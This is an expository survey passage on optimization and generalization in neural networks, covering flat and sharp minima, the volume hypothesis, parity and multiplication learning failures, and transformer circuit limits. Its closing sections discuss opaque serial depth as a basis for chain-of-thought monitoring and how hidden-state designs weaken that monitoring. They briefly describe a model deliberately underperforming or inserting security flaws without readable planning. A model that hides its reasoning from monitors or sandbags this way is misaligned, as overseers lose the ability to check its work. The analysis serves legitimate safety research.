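Flatter minima do not always do better on new data. All the minima of the two-weight network compute the same function, so the step size affects which weights training finds but not the network's predictions. In larger networks too, rescaling one layer up and the next one down can make a minimum sharper without changing the function. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) give a more practical counterexample in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. They trained some networks on a small part of the MNIST set of handwritten digits and others on much more of it, then measured the loss and sharpness of every network on the small part alone.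 The networks trained on more data also had a low loss there and did far better on new digits, but their minima were sharper.

### The volume of good solutions

Some researchers think the training method matters less. According to the volume hypothesis, most weight settings that fit the training data also do well on new data, so nearly any method of finding a fit would work.

A counting argument supports it. Suppose a fraction p of all weight settings computes the right function. A function with error rate ε on new cases fits n independent training examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). On average, settings that fit the data but have an error rate of ε or more therefore take up at most a fraction e^(−εn) of the weight space. This is less than p once εn exceeds ln(1/p). For example, if p is e^(−1000), then with more than 100,000 examples, correct settings take up more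 of the space on average than settings that fit the data but have an error rate of 1 percent or more.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a result of this type for ReLU networks with continuous weights. A small network fits inside a larger one in many ways, because the weights into an unused neuron hardly matter if the weights out of it are close to zero. Suppose a network of width w and depth d closely approximates the true function. Then a larger network of width W and depth D, drawn at random from all those that fit the data, has error at most of order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. A network with W = 1,000 and D = 10 has about nine million weights, but for a target with w = 10 and d = 3, wdWD is only 300,000. A version of the theorem allows some corrupted labels. Nobody can draw such networks at realistic sizes, and Madhow and Wang use the procedure to study what the architecture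 contributes without the optimizer.

For tiny problems, it is feasible to draw random weights repeatedly until the network fits the training data. Chiang and colleagues (2023) report in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* that training methods without gradients matched SGD's test accuracy when data were scarce. Peleg and Hein found that this depended on SGD's initial weights. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, random drawing gave an average test accuracy of 82.8 percent. SGD scored 83.6 percent from the large initial weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, but 96.3 percent from standard ones. The large weights made the loss tiny as soon as the network fitted the data, so the gradients almost vanished and SGD effectively stopped early. Making the networks wider helped SGD but not random drawing, and making them deeper hurt both.

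In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of training data affects the gap in test accuracy between gradient descent and a typical weight setting that fits the data. They used a technique from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy in networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. For their basic network on MNIST, the typical setting that fits 30 examples has a test accuracy of 28.5 percent, compared with 58.7 percent for gradient descent. With 600 examples, the figures are 75.0 and 88.5 percent, so the gap narrows from about 30 points to 13.5. The gap also generally narrowed in their other networks and on a second dataset.

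They think this could reconcile the earlier results, since the optimizer would matter most when data are scarce and the architecture would matter more as data accumulate. Their MNIST results support this less clearly when expressed as error rates. With 30 examples, the typical fitting network makes 1.7 times as many errors as one trained by gradient descent, and with 600 it makes 2.2 times as many. On the second dataset, Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell. The trend may continue in larger networks with ordinary weights and far more data, but 600 examples are too few to tell. Theoretical results are also mixed. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network, random drawing generalizes worse as width increases and better as depth increases.

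Fan and colleagues estimated the volume around minima by moving away from each one in 500 random directions until the loss passed a threshold. They compared ordinary minima with "poisoned" minima, which they produced by adding wrongly labelled examples to the training set. The poisoned minima fit the original data but do poorly on new images, like the model that Zhang and colleagues' theorem guarantees, and they almost always had less volume than the ordinary ones. But networks trained on a larger amount of correctly labelled data, which do better on new images, also had less volume when measured on the small dataset. Small volume may therefore help explain why training misses very good minima as well as very bad ones.

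### Simplicity and Bayesian selection

Accounts based on small weights, flatness or volume often conclude that training tends to produce simple functions. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object that these accounts rely too heavily on the word "simple". Classical learning theory has a theorem about simple classes of functions. If a class is too limited to fit arbitrary labels, a low training error probably means a low error on new data. The newer accounts concern simple individual functions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links this kind of simplicity to good performance. How simple a function looks also depends on the language used to describe it.

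Madhow and Wang's theorem, which appeared two months later, partly fills the gap for randomly drawn networks by assuming that a small network computes the true function. Sterkenburg and colleagues say that such explanations need assumptions of this kind, about the world, and that these assumptions are seldom defended.

Singular learning theory, due mainly to Watanabe, gives the most precise account of selection among minima, but it describes a different kind of learner, a Bayesian one. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights, raises the probability of those that predict the data well, and averages their predictions instead of settling on one set of weights. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient λ. The volume of weights whose expected log loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly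 like ε^λ as ε shrinks, so a smaller λ means that near-optimal weights are more plentiful.

With d weights and a single bowl-shaped minimum, λ is d/2. In the two-weight network, the minima form a curve and the loss rises with the square of the distance from it, so the volume is proportional to √ε and λ is ½ instead of 1. Watanabe proved that, if the true distribution lies in the class, the learner's expected excess log loss on new data is approximately λ/n after n examples. The probability the learner assigns to the neighbourhood of a particular optimal setting falls roughly as n^(−λ), where λ is the coefficient for that neighbourhood. If two groups of optimal settings have coefficients of 10 and 12, then after 10,000 examples the learner assigns the first group about 10⁸ times the probability of the second, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

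These optimal settings can differ only on inputs outside the data's distribution, so no test on similar data could reveal which one the learner favours. The theory doesn't establish that the favoured setting is the one people want, and Levine notes that it doesn't rule out a shortcut that matches the intended behaviour in training and fails elsewhere.

Researchers don't yet know whether gradient descent makes the same choice. They can estimate λ around the weights that a training run has reached, and Levine describes the estimate as jumping during training when new internal structure forms. The estimate does not yet predict what training will find.

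### What this means for assurance

A developer who got Liu and colleagues' 56 percent model would discover the problem on the first held-out test. Testing is enough to catch bad minima for any property that can be measured on inputs like those in training. Arguments from global minima are supposed to help where testing cannot, such as on untried inputs.

Levine describes small networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite group (a set with a rule for combining its elements) and rely on different internal components from one random seed to the next. Levine warns that networks with equally low loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. The warning applies to language models too, although none of the experiments above trained one. The lowest possible loss of a language model is unknown, so equal loss does not even show that two such models are at global minima.

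One way for an argument from global minima to deal with unwanted minima is to prove that every global minimum has the desired property, if necessary after changing the loss to exclude those that lack it. Adding a weight penalty is one such change, but the proof must then be about the penalized loss, and training must reach a minimum of that loss. A common loss for training on human preferences also has unwanted global minima.

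The other way is to show that training selects a good minimum. This requires a result that covers the actual optimizer, starting weights and step size, and that concerns the desired property rather than average accuracy. An argument that bad minima are rare, such as one about dangerous predictors made for the Scientist AI proposal, also needs evidence that training avoids rare minima. Plain SGD failed to avoid them when Liu and colleagues ran it from bad starting weights.

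Existing theory is far from providing this even for a toy problem. Levine recalls an agent that learned to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Levine reduces the game to one dimension and asks how likely a two-layer network is to learn "move right" instead of "go to the coin". The answer is unknown for networks of finite width, even those with two hidden neurons.

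## Parity and multiplication: functions a network can represent but training misses

The image classifiers reached the lowest possible training error, and the question was which of many minima they had reached. On some other tasks, gradient descent stops improving long before it reaches the lowest possible loss, even though some setting of the network's weights would compute the right function and achieve that loss. The best-studied examples are parity, where theorists can prove much of what goes wrong, and the multiplication of whole numbers, where the evidence comes from experiments.

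### A small network for parity

A parity function picks out some of the n bits in its input and outputs 1 if an odd number of the chosen bits are ones, and 0 otherwise. If bits 1, 3 and 4 are chosen, the string 10110 is labeled 1 and the string 10010 is labeled 0. The learner gets random strings with their correct labels, but not the list of chosen bits.

One hidden layer of ReLU neurons is enough to compute any parity. Let s be the number of ones among the k chosen bits. The expression

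ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − 2 ReLU(s − 3) + …

with k terms equals 0 when s is 0, 1 when s is 1, 0 again when s is 2, and so on. Each neuron adds up the chosen bits and subtracts a constant, so a network with n hidden neurons has room for every parity of n bits. The correct weights have zero loss, which makes them a global minimum.

The examples also contain enough information to identify which bits count. Each one gives an equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and school algebra can solve these equations. With 30 bits, about 40 random examples are almost always enough.

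In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU neurons on random parities of n bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew. At around 30 bits, the network still did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

### Why the gradient says so little about the right subset

Write the label as h(x), equal to +1 or −1, and the network's output as p(x). With the squared error ½(p − h)², the slope of the population loss with respect to a weight w is

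E[p · ∂p/∂w] − E[h · ∂p/∂w],

where E is the average over all inputs. Only the second term depends on which parity is correct. It measures how strongly the labels correlate with the derivative ∂p/∂w.

Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they have zero correlation with each other. No function can correlate strongly with many functions that are uncorrelated among themselves. In fact, the squared correlations of ∂p/∂w with all 2ⁿ parities add up to its mean square, so their average is only 2⁻ⁿ of that. Adding up over all the weights gives the theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues:

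Var ≤ G² / 2ⁿ.

Here Var is the mean squared distance between the gradient for one randomly chosen parity and the average gradient over all parities, and G² is a bound on the mean squared length of the gradient of the network's output. For 30 bits, 2ⁿ is about 1.07 billion, so Var is at most about a billionth of G². The typical distance between the two gradients is the square root of Var, which is at most about G/33,000.

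Sampling noise hides a difference this small. In a gradient computed from b random examples, the squared noise is roughly G²/b. A batch would therefore need about a billion examples for the signal to match the noise, which is about the total number of 30-bit strings.

The bound holds for every architecture and every setting of the weights. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attribute the failure to this lack of information, not to local minima or saddle points. Their theorem assumes the target is drawn at random from a large collection of functions. A developer who knows in advance which bits count can build that knowledge into the model. As an example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a recurrent network that can solve the parity of all the bits. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) applies a similar analysis to collections of functions that are almost pairwise independent.

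### Statistical queries and SGD

To prove that a weak gradient makes learning fail, theorists need a precise description of what the learner is allowed to do. Kearns provided one with the statistical-query model. The learner chooses a bounded function of an input and its label, and receives the average of that function over the whole distribution, accurate to within some tolerance. It can use each answer to choose its next query, but it never sees individual examples.

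Kearns proved that no such learner can learn the class of all parities if its number of queries grows only polynomially in n and its tolerance shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial. The gradient of the population loss is a list of averages, one for each weight, so the theorem also covers gradient descent on that loss with limited numerical precision.

SGD is different because its batches are small enough for the gradients to retain information about individual examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the near-constant gradient does not prove that SGD fails on parity, because the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs.

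In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) worked out when these traces matter. Each step of their version of SGD limits every gradient entry to between −1 and 1, averages the gradients of b examples, and rounds the result to a multiple of ρ.

- If bρ² exceeds a constant times the logarithm of the number of steps times the number of weights, SGD can learn nothing that a statistical-query learner cannot, so Kearns's theorem applies.
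- If bρ is below 1/8, a single example can shift the average by more than the rounding error. SGD can then imitate any algorithm that learns from examples, including one that solves the equations for parity.

With a precision of one thousandth, SGD has this power for any batch of fewer than 125 examples, while the impossibility result requires batches on the order of a million examples or more. Neither result covers the sizes in between.

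The imitation requires a specially built network. Its connections and starting weights make the steps of SGD carry out the steps of the other algorithm, and its neurons use an activation function with five straight pieces. The result rules out a general proof that small-batch SGD cannot learn parity, but it gives no reason to expect an ordinary network with ordinary starting weights to succeed. The experiments at 30 bits are better evidence about ordinary networks.

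Abbe and colleagues also explain why nobody should expect a general guarantee that training finds a global minimum. Networks of moderate size can compute any function that a computer can compute quickly. If SGD always found a global minimum, it could efficiently learn all these functions from examples, which is impossible if secure cryptography exists. Blum and Rivest's NP-hardness result applies even to a network with two hidden neurons and data labelled by such a network. These results establish that training fails on some datasets, but not how common those datasets are.

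### Hard learning without bad local minima

Theorems rule out bad local minima in deep linear networks, but these networks can represent only linear functions, and parity is not linear. It was therefore unclear whether a model could have an equally good loss landscape and still contain functions that gradient descent cannot learn. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that tree tensor networks have both properties.

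A tree tensor network replaces the chain of matrices in a deep linear network with a tree. Each node combines the vectors from its branches by an operation that is linear in each vector separately, as the product xy is linear in x and in y. A bit enters the tree as the vector (1, 0) for 0 or (0, 1) for 1. A node with two incoming branches then needs eight weights, enough to store the truth table of any two-input logic gate.

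An exclusive-or gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A tree of n − 1 such gates computes the parity of n bits, and replacing some of the gates with ones that ignore an input gives the parity of any subset of those bits. The class therefore contains all the parities, and by Kearns's theorem gradient descent cannot learn it in a polynomial number of steps.

Furman and colleagues prove that, for any target the tree can compute, every minimum-norm local minimum of the squared error is a global minimum with zero loss. A point has minimum norm if no other weights that compute the same function have a smaller sum of squares. In the two-weight network, this means u and v have the same size. Gradient flow that starts at a minimum-norm point stays at such points, and a weight penalty pulls other runs toward them. From any point with nonzero loss, whether or not it has minimum norm,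 a continuous path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising along the way.

A second theorem describes where training can stall. At any point with zero gradient that is not a global minimum, some connection in the tree uses fewer dimensions than it has, so the network behaves like a smaller one. Furman and colleagues checked both theorems in Lean. They also show that bad local minima can return if the theorems' assumptions, which include squared error and a tree without cycles, are relaxed arbitrarily.

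For the parity of all n bits, one of these stalling points has every weight equal to ½. The network then gives both possible answers a score of ½, whatever the input. Furman and colleagues prove that this point is a saddle of order at least n/2, which means that moving a small distance r away from it lowers the loss by at most

C · r^(n/2 + 1),

where C does not depend on r.

The saddle is so flat because the loss can fall only if the output starts to correlate with the parity, and a function that ignores even one bit has no correlation with it. Each of the n/2 nodes at the bottom of the tree reads two bits, so all of them have to change together, and the gain is many small changes multiplied together.

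With 32 bits the exponent is 17, so halving the distance cuts the largest possible gain by a factor of about 131,000. In the three-weight linear network, the loss near the origin falls with the cube of the distance, and starting ten times closer to the saddle made the escape take ten times as long. With an exponent of 17, the same change would make it take about 10¹⁵ times as long.

It is less certain that such saddles are the reason parity is hard to learn. The proof establishes that the saddle exists, but not that typical training runs pass near it. It also concerns one fixed function, the parity of all the bits, whereas Kearns's theorem depends on the learner not knowing which of 2ⁿ parities is correct. Furman and colleagues conjecture that similar saddles may arise for hard targets more generally. Their proof does show that gradient descent can fail to find the intended function in feasible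 time, even when the function is in the class and the loss has no bad minimum-norm local minima.

### Transformers and "unlearnable" functions

Language models use the transformer architecture, whose attention layers let each position in a text draw on information from other positions. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026), Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga prove that a single layer cannot compute parity but four layers can, for inputs of every length. Their four-layer construction uses the usual softmax attention and needs no information about the input's length. Yet transformers trained on parity consistently fail to learn it.

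Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, look for the reason in the functions that random weights produce. The sensitivity of a function at a given input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped individually. The parity of all N bits has sensitivity N at every input. A majority function, which outputs 1 if more than half of the bits are ones, has zero sensitivity at most inputs, because one flip changes the output only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal.

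They prove that a transformer with random weights has, with probability one, at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs of zero sensitivity at every sufficiently large length N, where D is the width of the model and L the number of layers. Parity has no such inputs, so almost every setting of the weights fails to compute it once the inputs are long enough.

The theorem doesn't specify how long that is, but its formula implies a minimum. For a model with 12 layers and a width of 768, the formula gives about N²⁷ inputs of zero sensitivity. This is more than the total number of N-bit strings until N passes 200, so the theorem cannot apply to shorter inputs for such a model.

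Kövér and colleagues call a function "unlearnable" if it has too few inputs of zero sensitivity. Their theorem fixes a margin by which the model's output must clear the threshold between the two answers, and shows that almost every weight setting misses this margin on some input of every sufficiently large length. "Almost every" means all except a set with zero volume. The word "unlearnable" therefore has a narrower meaning here than it suggests, because gradient descent can end in a set with zero volume. In the two-weight network, the curve uv = 1 has no area, so random weights miss it with probability one, but gradient descent usually converges to it.

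Kövér and colleagues connect the theorem to training through Bayesian learning, in which weights that start with zero probability keep it after any amount of data. They acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian. In their experiments, transformers failed on parity and learned majority, as the theory suggests. But at moderate lengths the transformers also reliably learned to copy the first bit, a function that also counts as unlearnable because its sensitivity is 1 at every input.

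The fixed margin makes the standard very strict. The theorem applies to transformers whose layer normalization, which rescales the vector at each position, lacks the small constant that normally prevents division by zero. With that constant, no weights can compute a function at a fixed margin for arbitrarily long inputs unless the function gives every long input the same answer. Kozachinskiy and colleagues require only that the correct answer has the highest probability, by any margin.

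### Multiplying four-digit numbers

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and output the digits of the product in order, starting with the units. Writing a₀ and b₀ for the units of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ for the tens, and so on, each digit cₖ of the product comes from a running sum tₖ:

tₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + ⌊tₖ₋₁ / 10⌋,  cₖ = tₖ mod 10.

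The term ⌊tₖ₋₁ / 10⌋ is the carry from the previous digit. For 12 × 34, the running sums are 8, then 6 + 4 = 10, then 3 + 1 = 4, so the digits from right to left are 8, 0 and 4, and the product is 408. A digit in the middle of an eight-digit product depends on many pairs of input digits, some directly and others through the carries.

Bai and colleagues trained their main model, which had two layers with four attention heads each, from scratch on 80,800 examples. Under what they call standard fine-tuning, each example contains only the two numbers and their product. The model got fewer than 1 percent of the products entirely right. It got about 81 percent of individual digits right, the same after 60 passes through the data as after 13.

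They then trained the same architecture with implicit chain-of thought, where the training examples at first include written-out reasoning steps. For 12 × 34, the steps are the partial products 48 and 360 and their sum. After each pass through the data, they removed eight more tokens from the beginning of the steps, until none were left and the model had to answer directly. It then got all 1,000 test products right.

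| Model and training | Products entirely correct |
|---|---|
| 2 layers, questions and answers only | under 1% |
| 12 layers, questions and answers only | under 1% |
| 2 layers, reasoning steps gradually removed | 100% |
| 2 layers, extra loss on the running sums | 99% |

The successful and unsuccessful two-layer models have the same architecture, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the failure. Some setting of the weights computes the products correctly, at least on every test case, but standard training did not find it.

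The losses for individual digits show where training stalled. The model quickly learned the first two digits and the last one, c₀, c₁ and c₇, and later c₂. Once it had learned c₂, the middle digits, c₃ to c₆, were the only remaining source of gradients, but their losses stayed level and the model never learned them. When Bai and colleagues changed single input digits, the model's middle outputs did not respond to all the inputs they should depend on.

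To fix this, they attached a linear readout to two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to predict the running sum tₖ at each output position, adding its squared error to the ordinary loss. With this added term, the two-layer model reached 99 percent accuracy without any written-out steps.

Bai and colleagues conclude that standard training gets stuck in a local optimum. Their loss curves don't establish this, because a loss that stops falling could also indicate a very flat saddle or a signal too weak to distinguish from noise. The claim that larger models don't help also needs qualification. Their own 12-layer model did no better, but they cite a fine-tuned two-billion-parameter model that levelled off at 95 percent, which is short of perfect but far above 1 percent.

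### A two-dimensional layout

Bai and colleagues blame the difficulty on long-range dependencies, since a digit of the product depends on input digits far away in the sequence. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) replies that these dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line and processing them with a transformer, not from multiplication itself.

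Wei multiplies two n-bit binary numbers on a grid that starts with the product aᵢbⱼ in row i and column j. At each step, every value outside the first column moves one row down and one column to the left. In the first column, any cell that holds 2 or more keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the cell below. Every step involves only neighbouring cells. For 3 times 3, the grid starts with four ones, and after three steps the first column reads 1, 0, 0, 1 from the top, which is 9 in binary with the units first.

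To learn this rule, Wei used a neural cellular automaton, a small network that repeatedly updates every cell from its immediate neighbourhood. It has 321 parameters and took 15 seconds to train on numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It then multiplied every tested pair correctly at lengths up to 4,096 bits, though the longer tests used only 50 pairs each.

Besides the change in layout, the grid already contains all the products of pairs of bits, so the model only has to add them up. Wei also ran the correct rule to a random intermediate state and trained the model to predict the next one, so the training data include every stage of the algorithm. The architecture matters too, since transformers trained on the same grids predicted single steps perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had to repeat the steps on grids larger than those in training.

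Wei's experiment therefore shows that multiplication is easy to learn with a suitable combination of layout, architecture and training. This is consistent with the finding that a transformer reading digits in a line stalls under standard training, and Wei accepts that the long-range dependencies are real in that setting.

### Why intermediate supervision helps

Every successful multiplication method described so far trains the model on intermediate results as well as final answers, an approach called intermediate supervision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had tested the same idea on a version of parity. Their model received k small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and had to output the parity of the slopes. One part of the network gave each image a score, and another part combined the scores.

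When the only label was the final parity, training worked for one or two images but failed completely for three or more, even after 20,000 steps. When the first part of the network was also trained on the slope of each line, the network found a good solution in only 2,500 steps. Researchers studying a similar task had earlier blamed local minima. Measurements in this experiment suggested that the problem was the gradient, whose signal almost disappeared in the noise once there were three images.

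When a model learns a parity from its final label, partial progress does not lower the loss. If the parity depends on ten bits and the model has identified nine of them, the parity of those nine matches the label only half the time, which is no better than guessing. The loss therefore does not guide training toward the tenth bit.

Now suppose each example also gives the running parity after each of the chosen bits, and the model receives the previous value when it predicts the next one. Each new label is the exclusive-or of the previous value and one more bit. For 30 bits, that leaves at most 30 candidates at each stage instead of a billion, and the upper bound on the squared signal in the gradient rises from about G²/10⁹ to G²/30. The higher bound removes the reason for expecting training to fail, though it does not prove that training succeeds.

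Multiplication is similar, but with remainders modulo 10 instead of modulo 2. The digit c₃ depends on four products and a carry, and getting three of the products right gives little information about the digit. A label for the running sum is more informative, because each product adds to it directly and a partly correct sum is closer to the target than a random guess. Once the model represents the running sum, it only has to divide by 10 to get the digit (the remainder) and the carry (the quotient).

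An argument based on global minima still works with an auxiliary loss like the one for running sums if the class contains weights that get both the running sums and the digits right, because those weights minimize both parts of the loss at once. Adding the auxiliary loss then makes a good minimum easier to reach, and the digits are still correct at that minimum. But somebody must know the right intermediate results. School textbooks give them for multiplication, but a developer who could write down the running parities for the parity problem would already know which bits count toward the parity.

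On these tasks the loss stays well above zero, so a developer can see that training has failed. In a language model trained on general text, one such skill would hardly affect the total loss, so the same failure could go unnoticed unless someone tested for it.

These failures concern small models that were trained only on questions and answers and had to give the answer directly, so they don't show that current AI systems cannot multiply. Bai and colleagues note that some recent proprietary models solve multi-digit multiplication, possibly with tools. Changes to training can also make a large difference without tools or written-out steps. Wei cites work by Qiu and colleagues, who combined several such changes and raised a transformer's accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0 to 99.9 percent.

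## What a transformer cannot compute in one pass, and safety arguments from inability

The networks that failed at parity and multiplication could represent the right function, but training did not produce it. Other functions lie outside the hypothesis class, so no choice of weights would let the network compute them. A safety argument based on such a limit needs no premise about global minima or gradient descent, and it applies to every input the model may receive.

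### A fixed number of layers

A transformer writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It makes one forward pass for each token, in which each layer processes the output of the layer below and the last layer gives probabilities for the next token. A longer text gives each layer more positions to process in parallel, but it does not add layers.

Later passes can read stored results from earlier ones, but the limit still applies because each layer can read only what the layer below it computed, at the current position or an earlier one. The top layer's results can therefore reach the bottom layer only through the token the model outputs.

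Complexity theorists study such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length n. The gates may include ones that output the majority value of their inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in TC0 if it calculates with numbers of about log n bits.

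Parity is in TC0. A harder problem is to find the final order of five cups in a row after n given shuffles, each of which can reorder all five. Barrington showed in 1989 that this is among the hardest problems in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits with two-input gates and depth that grows like log n. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no fixed transformer of the kind Merrill and Sabharwal studied can solve the cup problem for every n in a single pass.

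Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 is smaller, but this is unproven. Guo (2026) claims in *The Deterministic Horizon* to have made the strongest unconditional progress so far toward a related conjecture, that transformers cannot simulate modular arithmetic. The result is a lower bound against constant-depth circuits whose gates count modulo a prime. Razborov and Smolensky showed in the 1980s that such circuits cannot compute majority, which TC0 circuits compute easily, so Guo's bound is still far from one against TC0.

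### What written steps add

The cup problem becomes easy if the model can write down the order after each shuffle. Each new order then depends only on the previous one and the next shuffle, so the model can compute it in one pass. Intermediate text that a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed how the class of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of written steps. For an input of length n, about log n steps add little. A number of steps proportional to n is enough for every problem that can be solved with a fixed amount of memory in one pass through the input, including the cups problem. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The last two results assume a slightly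 generalized form of layer normalization. Li, Liu and colleagues proved a similar result the same year for transformers that compute with a constant number of bits per number. If the model's width grows like log n, T written steps are enough to imitate any circuit with T gates.

These theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

### When the intended function is outside the class

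Suppose a developer wants a model to name the final order of the cups in one pass, for lists of any length. If the conjecture holds, the intended function is not in the class, and neither more data nor a better optimizer will help. The developer has to let the model write out intermediate steps, give it more layers for longer lists, or have it call a program.

The theorem implies that every fixed transformer gets at least one input wrong at infinitely many list lengths, but it doesn't establish how many inputs the transformer gets wrong or how long the list must be before errors appear. Shuffles can be combined in pairs, then the results in pairs again, so a thousand shuffles take only ten rounds. If each round needed two layers, a 40-layer model could in principle handle about a million shuffles. The errors may therefore appear only on lists longer than any the model will receive.

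### Opaque serial depth

The same limit can also support a safety argument. If long step-by-step reasoning has to pass through written text, then a model cannot work out a complex harmful plan without producing text that a monitor can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this idea into a quantity that developers can calculate for an actual model.

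The definition of opaque serial depth treats the entire process of producing an answer as one circuit and marks some points in it, such as the written tokens, as interpretable. The depth is the length of the longest path between interpretable points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The size limit is necessary because a gigantic lookup table could do almost any computation in a shallow circuit.

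Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one step, as does applying a function such as ReLU to one number. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs. For a network with one input and two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, the first layer takes 2 steps, the second 4 and the output 3, so the depth is at most 9.

Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound, which is the direction an assurance needs. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand a bound of

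11,322 + 20 log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens. This comes to 11,662 at the model's maximum length, and doubling the length would add only 20. Their automatic calculator gives bounds about 28 percent higher in a few seconds.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different gates and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

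depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the width and S the length of the text. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, the depth is about 5,160. Making the model four times as wide raises this by only 9 percent. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with a written chain of thought above 17,000, and growth over recent years has been slow.

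A bound on depth provides assurance only if the harmful plan needs more serial steps than the bound allows and somebody reading the text can recognize the plan.

### Architectures with hidden state

The bound depends on the model passing only text from one step to the next, and several newer designs break this condition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare how the depth grows for a model with L layers and width D that processes T tokens:

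| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer with written reasoning | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers, which pass a hidden state along the text | (L + T) log D |
| C reasoning steps in hidden vectors instead of words | L·C(log T + log D) |
| Memory that stores activations between queries | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

Meta's COCONUT, an example of the third design, feeds the model's final hidden state back into the first layer instead of writing a token. A thousand such steps would raise the depth of the 60-layer model from about 5,000 to about 5 million. A looped transformer, which runs its layers several times for each token, multiplies the depth by the number of loops.

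The table can overstate the depth of recurrent layers. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba, a well-known recurrent design, has a mathematically equivalent parallel form, so its depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's.

The result also depends on what counts as interpretable. DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens at once and refines them over several rounds, passing continuous vectors between rounds. Engels, McDougall and colleagues calculated in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) that the model's depth is at most 608,016 if those vectors are opaque and 23,571 if they are interpretable. The bound for the corresponding ordinary Gemma model is 21,235, so DiffusionGemma's bound is either 28.6 or 1.1 times as large. Engels and colleagues argue that researchers can often work out what the vectors encode. Sheffield and colleagues count the vectors as opaque and expect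 methods for interpreting them to work less well in larger models.

To reduce the room for judgement, Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule based on how developers build the model. An output counts as interpretable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human-understandable material, and if developers have not added new kinds of output to it or changed the model to treat it as a different type of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not affect this status, even if it makes the text unreadable in practice. A developer can therefore calculate the depth before training begins, but a low depth doesn't guarantee readable reasoning.

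The measure is hard for outsiders to apply, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows. Sheffield and colleagues report that its chain of thought is much harder to monitor than its predecessors', and that some reporting suggests a looped design. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that its computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues reply that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, which may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. The public evidence does not settle whether greater depth made the chain of thought harder to monitor.

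### Harm that needs little depth

Even if the bound on a model's serial computation holds, nobody has a lower bound on how much a harmful act requires. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a theorem on planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions with uncertain results. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuit whose depth grows like log n can solve all such planning problems. This is another asymptotic result about the hardest cases, so it doesn't imply that any particular plan takes more than 17,000 steps.

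Many harmful acts require little planning. A model could give a slightly worse answer than it is able to, or leave a familiar kind of security flaw in a program. If training has built such a habit into the weights, the model can act on it in any pass without carrying a plan from one token to the next.

Training can also move reasoning out of the text, as it did with the partial products in multiplication. Sheffield and colleagues note that moving steps into a single pass leaves the depth unchanged. The bound limits how much a model can do in one pass, but a developer cannot tell from the bound alone which tasks fit.

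### Text that exists but is not candid

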